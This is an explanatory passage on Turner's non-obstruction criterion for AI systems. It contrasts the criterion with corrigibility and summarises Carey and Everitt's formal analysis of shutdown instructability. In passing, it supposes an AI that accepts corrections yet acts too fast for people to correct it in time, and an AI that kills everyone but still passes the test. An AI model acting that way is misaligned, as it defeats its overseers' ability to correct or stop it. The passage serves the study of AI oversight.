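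Under this criterion, unlike with an average, small gains on 99 goals can't make up for a loss on the hundredth, and listing a goal ten times changes nothing. The criterion also measures people's abilities directly, so a robot can't pass by preserving only its own abilities. In the garden example, paving fails if the set includes even one goal that needs the plants, however little weight an average would give that goal.

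Non-obstruction is also broader than corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. An AI that accepts every correction could still obstruct people by acting too fast for them to correct it in time. Even so, Turner expects designers to want corrigibility in practice, because they can't easily verify that a system is non-obstructive for a wide set of goals.

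The designer still has to choose the set of goals. Every AI system obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, so Turner leaves out silly goals like this. A designer might also want a system to obstruct people whose goal is torture. Requiring no loss on any goal can also rule out good plans, such as one that works 1% less well for one goal but far better for another that the person may turn out to have. Turner allows for a small tolerance, but someone has to choose its size.

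Whether an AI passes the non-obstruction test depends heavily on what would happen with the AI off. If another system were about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that did the same would pass. Nobody can calculate what people would achieve under every goal they might have, so Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to analyze AI systems rather than as a training objective. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyze non-obstruction alongside a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.
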